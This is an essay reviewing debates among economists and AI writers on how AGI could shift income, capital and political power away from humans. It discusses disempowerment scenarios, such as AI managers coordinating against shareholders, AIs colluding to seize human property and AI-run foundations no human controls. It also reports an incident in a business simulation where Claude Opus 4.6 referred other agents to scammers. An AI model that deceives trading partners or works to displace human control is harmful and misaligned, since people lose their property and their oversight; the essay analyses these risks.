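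They could have kept their position by indexing, which means owning a small piece of everything so that one's wealth grows as fast as the economy. Millidge thinks indexing is hardest when it matters most, during a technological revolution, because most growth then comes from new firms in new sectors, and investors who hold only existing firms miss it. Even today nobody can buy a piece of every startup. The best new firms may also not need outside money for long, because they can grow by reinvesting their own profits, as many early industrialists did after a small loan for a first factory or mine.

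When Patel raised this worry on his podcast in June 2026, suggesting that the golden age of indexing may have ended about five years earlier, Trammell was more optimistic. He said that private firms make up well under 20% of the value of US companies, excluding the tiny ones, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. He added that AI might reduce the paperwork that discourages companies from listing their shares. Indexing has become easier over the long run, and he guessed that this trend would continue. Imas said the outcome depends on whether AI is more like electricity, which mostly benefited the businesses and households that used it, or like social media, where the platforms kept the benefits. In the first case, almost every company would gain from AI, and an ordinary index fund would capture the gains.

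Trammell's reasons are good for the next decade or two, but they address only Millidge's point about access to shares, not his point about AIs that own things themselves. Millidge thinks that independent AIs would accumulate capital even if humans started with all of it, because investors can't predict exactly how much an AI-run business will make and so can't charge it for all of the surplus. He writes that even if only 1% goes to the newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically.

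How quickly it shrinks depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that humans start with everything, that a fraction λ of the return on their capital leaks to AIs, and that everyone reinvests all they get. Human wealth then grows at (1 − λ) times the rate of the whole economy. Once the economy has grown by a factor of G, humans own a share of

G^(−λ)

If the economy grows a thousandfold, a 1% leak leaves humans with 93% of it, a 10% leak with 50%, and a 50% leak with 3%. Humans could therefore tolerate a very small leak for a long time. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would make the leak large. But much of the rest currently goes to human founders and workers, and that share would go to AIs only if AIs could own property. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AIs that work for themselves. He expects such AIs to come from mistakes,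 from hostile humans, or from companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy.

Kulveit also doubts that ownership gives people much control. Shareholders already struggle to supervise managers, who know far more about the company and care more about any one decision. If the managers were AIs that thought faster than their shareholders and could coordinate with one another, people might lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

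Millidge thinks people will probably live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks, and that they may keep political power for longer than economic power. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay argued that peaceful disempowerment needn't be bad. The commenter said that AI agents could deserve to control the future just as human children do, and that discomfort with this idea comes from loyalty to one's own species. Someone could hold this view and still accept everything that Millidge and Kulveit predict, because the disagreement is about values.

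### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel had anticipated the political objection. *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the theory that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. If so, people might lose their political power once AI took away their economic power. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and that many people could have the second kind even if nobody had the first. They mention the fear that AI will help more people make biological weapons. A disgruntled worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid would be breaking the law, but they regard the law as a political arrangement that people could change.

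They want people to have enough power to demand a say in how the country is run, but hopefully not enough to cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, people started going to the gym. In the same way, a society could deliberately maintain the spread of power that work used to create. They warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. As long as it does survive, they think redistribution should get easier, because the government will no longer need to reward hard work and because voters think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

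In Mowshowitz's summary, Kulveit replies that the second kind of power won't last either. As humans' share of capital goes to zero, so does their share of the useful capacity for violence. Threats then stop working, and people lose control of the state too.

Kulveit's argument seems stronger here. A threat works only if the other side can't prevent it, and the same AI that helps somebody design a weapon could help a government find that person first. Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-equipped state to be able to predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect. The virus would also mainly threaten people. It might frighten a human billionaire, but a company with AI managers and robot workers could keep operating. A population armed well enough to frighten its rulers would be dangerous to itself, since one person could carry out the threat. The gym comparison also has a gap, because people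 who go to the gym benefit from it, whereas the people who would have to maintain a broad spread of power would gain by letting it lapse.

Trammell has since told Patel that he regards all the laws and customs reserving jobs such as judge, juror and legislator for humans as transitional. Once an AI-run political system is much more efficient than the alternatives, he said, such systems will probably tend to outcompete the others. This is close to the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it makes his own position harder to hold. It doesn't contradict the claim that democracy could survive, but it means somebody would have to protect democracy against competition.

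Mowshowitz makes a more hopeful point in *Dos Capital*, though he thinks the scenario as a whole makes little sense. People with no leverage would depend on charity from governments or private donors, but in such a rich world the charity would cost very little. A small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort. So people might not need much power over the state as long as its rulers remained slightly generous.

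### A foundation that does as it is told

In the discussion under the 2026 post, Kulveit gave an example without misaligned AIs, which some readers took to be his main worry. A wealthy philanthropist sets up an "Ultimate Foundation for Scientific Progress" to advance science. AIs govern it, because humans would be less reliable guardians of the mission. The foundation does research, keeps the resulting intellectual property and reinvests the income from it in more research. The philanthropist may later have second thoughts, but by then it is too late.

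Every AI in the foundation follows its instructions, but no human receives any of the income or can influence how the foundation spends it. Kulveit says that Trammell's accounting treats any such concentration of capital and intelligence as human-aligned because humans started it. If enough founders did the same, humans could end up owning almost none of the world's capital, even if every AI did what it was told.

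Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect something similar. They predict that foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly, will receive a growing share of income, and they say AIs may be much better than humans at keeping commitments. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but that rule would hardly matter if returns were much higher. A foundation that earned 30% and spent 5% would still grow by 25% a year.

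A government could raise the minimum, or require human trustees with the power to change the mission. Trammell and Patel suggest minimum spending rules for wealthy individuals too. These remedies would work for the foundation without any advance in AI alignment, but they require a government that answers to the people who would benefit.

### Who would protect what people own

Guive Assadi argues that human property might survive even if humans couldn't defend it. He proposes giving property rights to AIs. AIs that owned things would have a stake in the legal system, and they would respect human property to protect their own. An AI that helped seize a human's house would weaken the rules that protected its own data centre.

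Mowshowitz objects that AIs with property rights would get better returns than humans and end up with nearly all the capital, even if nobody stole anything. He adds that AIs might coordinate to take human property while continuing to respect each other's. Wealthy groups with little power have often been robbed this way, usually without the robbers losing their own property as a result. Assadi's argument works best while the law can't easily separate human owners from AI owners, for example because both hold shares in the same companies. But the law could easily draw a line between humans and machines, which would weaken the argument.

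Imas worries about a more ordinary danger, that a human politician could cut off people's income. Under a universal basic income, the government sends everyone a regular payment. If people depend on that payment and can't work, he told Patel, "it really matters who's in power". Today people can earn income from their labour whoever wins the election. He thinks replacing that labour with a payment from elected officials would be a dangerous way to distribute power, and he sees an advantage in universal basic capital, under which everyone owns shares.

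When Patel asked whether the same problem would affect any government programme, Imas answered that a person with shares is just a normal shareholder with property rights. This is partly right, because a government can end a benefit by leaving it out of the next budget, whereas it would have to take shares away from millions of owners, including rich ones who would fight back. In their essay, Trammell and Patel similarly favour redistributing capital itself, and not only the income from it, so that "real power" stays widespread. But a share is also a database record, and it protects people more than a monthly payment does only as long as the courts would rule against the government and the government would obey. Someone also has to decide which shares to hand out, which brings back the problem of indexing.

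Imas has continued to work on who holds power. In July 2026, he and Jacobs scored policies on human agency, a step towards the direct measurement of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. They suggested tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, how much AIs spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions AIs mostly make.

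## Copyable AI workers and the dispute over unstated assumptions

AI fits neither labour nor capital well, so it makes sense to count it separately. Kulveit explains why the division between labour and capital works today. Most capital consists of tools. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. A company can also order more tractors, while nobody can quickly increase the number of adults.

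A company could own an AI worker and start another copy whenever it needed one, as with capital. But the AI could also make decisions, learn and invent things, as people do. Kulveit notes that slave economies already blurred the line between labour and capital, because it is unclear which category enslaved people belong in. He leaves open whether people would own AIs like ordinary capital or more like slaves, or whether AIs would own themselves.

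Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, add a third input called artificial labour. It combines with human labour into a total M:

M = [(1 − β)aᶿLᵖ + βΛᵖ]^(1/p)

Here L is human labour, Λ is artificial labour, and β is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The term aᶿ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep, and p, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. M combines with ordinary capital to produce output.

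The owners of artificial labour save part of their income, so automation may eventually pay for its own expansion, which Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. Until then, further automation depends partly on workers' savings. Adding artificial labour always increases the savings that don't come from wages, but it can raise or lower workers' income, depending on how easily artificial labour replaces them. The model repairs one textbook category, but artificial labour in it is still something that others own, so it can't represent an AI that keeps its earnings.

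### Counting competitors and finding the edge of a firm

Economists usually assume they can count the competitors in a market. Kulveit thinks AGI would make this harder, because people could copy a system, merge copies or split it into different versions. Suppose ten companies each let a copy of the same AI decide how much to sell. Legally, there would be ten competitors, but the copies might reason so similarly that they acted as one, even without communicating.

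The count can matter a lot. In one textbook model, n identical firms each choose how much to sell. Each unit costs $10 to make, nobody will pay more than $100, and every extra dollar on the price loses one sale. The price is then

(100 + 10n) / (n + 1)

The price is about $18 with ten competitors and $55 with one. A commenter under Kulveit's post wanted him to add market power to his list of neglected assumptions, arguing that most models assume near-perfect competition and that AI may concentrate power, especially among hardware companies.

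The boundary between what a firm does itself and what it buys is also uncertain. Ronald Coase argued in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that firms exist because giving instructions inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than buying on the market. Suppose a company can translate a document itself for $120. An outside translator charges $100, but finding one and checking the work costs another $30, so the company does the job itself. If AI cuts the cost of finding and checking to $1, the company should buy the translation. If AI also cuts the internal cost to $90, the company should go back to doing the job itself. Kulveit therefore expects firms to change size in directions that are hard to predict.

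Another commenter doubted that transaction costs would fall, because AI makes scams easier. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, other agents asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, and it gave them contact details for scammers. This is only one incident in a simulation, but it is a good reason not to assume that transaction costs will fall.

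### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Kulveit thinks that in the worst cases economists make contradictory assumptions. His example is comparative advantage, which someone has in a task when they give up less value than others would to do it, even if they are worse at every task. Some economists expect comparative advantage to keep human labour relevant, while also treating AIs as capital that companies can replicate.

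Suppose an AI can produce either 20 designs or 10 reports in an hour, and a person can produce one design or one report. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up two designs for each report it produces, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in reports.

If only 100 hours of AI time are available and designs sell for $15 each, the person is well worth hiring. Each report the person writes frees six minutes of AI time, which is enough for two more designs. An hour of human work is therefore worth up to $30.

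Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $0.50 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in reports, and an hour of human work still saves six minutes of AI time, but that time now costs only $0.05. If explaining the task and checking the result cost $0.10, the company would turn the person away even if they worked for free.

Kulveit says the theory would still be literally true if wages fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. He expects people to have trouble working at machine speed or understanding AIs that exchange their internal representations directly. On Patel's podcast, Trammell agreed that such frictions could keep people out. Even if a person could do the last tenth of a job, they might slow the rest or make the finished product worse. People still keep horses for entertainment, as *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out, but they keep far fewer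 than before cars.

The $0.50 price matters more than the ability to copy. Copying software costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity. Patel noted in June 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because smarter models had made its time more valuable. If scarce chips pushed the price of an hour of AI time up to $300, an hour of human work could again be worth $30. Kulveit's objection therefore depends on AI time becoming cheap, and economists who argue that comparative advantage will protect wages need to explain why AI time would stay expensive.

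### Wages tied to the price of computing

At least one economist had already dealt with much of this problem. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Only people may do some supplementary work, but only because their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

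If all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output approaches

Y = A(Q + cH)

Q is the total amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to do one worker's job, and A is what each unit of compute produces. A worker earns Ac, the value of the compute they save. Labour's share of income is

cH / (Q + cH)

As Q grows, this share approaches zero, although the wage stays at Ac.

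Restrepo explains why people and AIs don't specialise, even though Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might seem to imply that they should. If only people did some bottleneck work, it would hold back growth while everything else expanded, so it would be worth using some compute there too. Similarly, in trade theory, a country much larger than its partner may produce both goods and determine their relative price.

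The share could take a long time to reach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. He suggests that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human contribution negligible. The share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

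Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

This works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Kulveit disputes this kind of assumption. Short of slavery, nobody can take away a person's ability to work, but governments and armies have often taken people's land.

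### Can the labour share reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) replies to Trammell and Patel. He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but thinks the share would reach 100% only under extreme conditions. Capital would have to either be a perfect substitute for labour in every task or keep growing forever.

Growth can continue forever only if investors keep finding it worthwhile to add capital, however much already exists. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware could lose 30% of its value each year, mainly because newer models make it obsolete. If savers also want a 3% return, a machine has to earn 33% of its price every year. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 70% or 80%.

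Restrepo gets a labour share of zero by assuming that compute grows without limit. Albrecht questions that assumption, but both can be right about what follows from their own premises.

Obsolescence seems a weak reason for growth to stop, though. Old machines lose value because the same money buys better ones each year. If the extra computing power stayed equally useful, the return on each new dollar would keep rising while the required return stayed at 33%. Shortages of land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, are a more convincing limit. But even a capital share of 80% would be twice the top of its historical range in rich countries.

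Albrecht also finds a tension between Trammell and Patel's prediction about inequality, which assumes that capital accumulates readily when returns are good, and their tax remedy, which assumes that owners keep investing when taxes reduce those returns. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax means that an investment must earn 10% before tax to attract them. Fewer investments then qualify, so companies have less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of investing it.

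In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz replies that the government could use the revenue to support workers. He also asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour once it has already done so. This is a little unfair, since Albrecht is mainly interested in the decades before that happens. His better point is that treating AI simply as capital, and treating capital and labour as the only inputs that matter, already assumes a lot.

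### Broad analyses and narrow models

Kulveit considers two ways of reasoning about a post-AGI economy sound. The first is to include every consideration that could reverse the conclusion. If assumptions about property raise questions about government, and those raise questions about military technology, the analyst has to address them all. Kulveit thinks forecasts and policy advice require this approach. The second is to build a narrow model, state all its assumptions, and make clear where it applies.

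Kulveit objects to economists building a narrow model and presenting it as a broad analysis, which they rarely do openly. He compares this to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the modest claim is the mathematics in the paper, with its assumptions listed, while the bold claim spreads through summaries and tweets without those assumptions.

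Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten crucial considerations. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, he says, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds.

The arithmetic is correct, since 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006. But it applies only if the ten assumptions are independent and one wrong assumption is enough to ruin the analysis. If they amount to two independent questions, such as whether AI is aligned and whether institutions survive, the chance of getting both right is 0.6², or 36%.

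A conclusion can also be right even if an assumption behind it is wrong. Suppose each of the ten assumptions has a 60% chance of being right, and each wrong one has only a 50% chance of ruining the conclusion. The conclusion then survives each assumption with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and survives all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

If a conclusion is a yes-or-no answer and every mistake literally reverses it, two mistakes cancel out, so the original answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. With ten independent considerations, the chance of that is (1 + 0.2¹⁰)/2, almost exactly 50%. Kulveit would still be right that the analysis was useless, because a coin toss would do as well. An analysis with a 0.6% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question would be very useful, since readers could believe the opposite.

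Long chains of assumptions are a problem for pessimists too. Mowshowitz quotes Séb Krier, who thinks speculation about the distant future depends on too many compounding assumptions to be a good basis for action now, except in rare cases. This objection is stronger against Kulveit's prediction if wages, property and political power all have to fail in sequence than if people could lose influence in several independent ways.

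### One disclaimer or ten

A sympathetic critic in the comments agreed that economists can easily build models that are rigorous but misguided, and wanted examples of conclusions that fail. The critic said that predictions of explosive growth and a falling labour share don't seem to depend on whether AIs consume things or influence what people want.

Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to focus on individual papers, but said the central assumptions in both of his examples were unstated and unlikely to hold. He put the odds that they hold at about 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu and 1 in 100 for Trammell. He also endorsed six points from Claude Opus 4.6's analysis of Trammell and Patel's essay.

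His comment gives no calculation for either figure. The figure for Acemoglu looks overconfident because Acemoglu's forecast ends in 2034, and AGI could arrive later or businesses could be slow to use it.

After reading the Claude analysis, the critic thought the six points could be reduced to two: AI might be misaligned, and law, democracy or markets might break down. The critic concluded that Trammell should say he assumes neither will happen, but that he needn't list ten assumptions.

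Kulveit rejected this summary. He said that it matters in a debate about distribution what or whom the AIs are aligned to, and gave the science foundation as an example. The critic accepted that alignment was more complicated than the proposed disclaimer suggested, but said that AIs with an advantage in finding investments could still invest on behalf of people, and would need only enough alignment to hand over the profits.

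The critic is right that a prediction about total output can still hold if ownership changes, but a claim about how people share that output can't, as Kulveit argues. Economists could cover the foundational assumption he identifies with a single disclaimer if they stated that humans continue to receive and control the income from capital. The disclaimer "we assume AI is aligned" doesn't include that condition.

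In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz had already written out such a list for Trammell and Patel's essay. He labels four of their premises as implicit:

- The universe continues to support human life and lets people thrive.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- People can control their decisions and invest sensibly, even though AIs are much more capable than they are.
- Private property remains secure at any scale, including the ownership of galaxies.

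Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion about inequality obviously follows from these premises. Like Kulveit, he objects to the premises themselves, and he finds it funny that they include charitable trusts accumulating capital but omit the possibility that AIs might do so.

### Other replies from economists

Neither Trammell nor Acemoglu appears to have replied directly to Kulveit's post. One economist in the comments largely agreed with it and blamed academic publishing. The economist wrote that small changes to established models are much easier to publish because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors prefer to avoid risk. If so, some economists may know that the standard assumptions are wrong and still have good career reasons to use them.

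The same commenter, a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, offered an alternative. *The Hardware-Software Framework* summarises a paper by Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka that replaces the division between capital and labour with one between physical action and instructions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the equations:

Y = F(X, S), where X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Hardware, X, combines physical capital K with human physical labour L. Software, S, combines human thought H with digital software Ψ. Production needs both hardware and software, but machines can replace human physical labour, and sufficiently advanced AI can replace human thought. Robots and AI models therefore fall into separate categories, rather than being grouped together because companies own both.

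The framework predicts that the labour share will fall sharply towards zero and that growth will probably become about ten times faster. The labour prediction is explicitly conditional on misaligned AI not causing an existential catastrophe first. The equations settle how to classify AI, but they don't specify who owns Ψ or receives the income from it.

Another commenter thought Kulveit was criticising introductory macroeconomics and overlooking economists such as Harold Demsetz, who explained property rights instead of assuming them. In Demsetz's theory, people establish property rights when the benefits exceed the cost of enforcing them. Since AI should make monitoring cheaper, the commenter expected property rights to become more detailed and better defended. That could well happen, but the owners would not necessarily be human.

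Korinek, whom Kulveit considers an exception, began a December 2025 lecture with much the same textbook model as other economists, but he treated the importance of labour as a pattern of the past two centuries rather than an economic law. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and the typical worker produced barely enough to live on. AI could make labour plentiful and put people back in a weak position.

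Korinek also denied that an economy needs human customers. It could run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", he said, although he didn't think people would want that. He still made some of the assumptions Kulveit worries about. For example, he proposed moving taxes from wages to consumption and eventually to the accumulation of AI capital, which requires a government that can collect them. He listed alignment as a separate problem and admitted that he had little to say about it. He seems to stand out for discussing these possibilities openly, even where he leaves them out of his equations.

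Imas defends a more modest use of models. On Patel's podcast, he said that economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting" and gave the example of Ricardo, who correctly expected machines to take over many jobs but didn't foresee the new ones that would appear. Imas would rather start with an outcome, such as a labour share of zero, and work out what could have caused it, so that economists know which data to collect.

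He applied this method to a popular scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment and the economy shrinks. He found that this would happen only if the owners of capital wanted to buy nothing more and also declined to invest their money. He considers this very unlikely when technology is advancing quickly.

This approach is close to what Kulveit means by a narrow model with clearly stated limits, and it isn't meant to predict the future. But economists can only work backwards from outcomes they have thought of.
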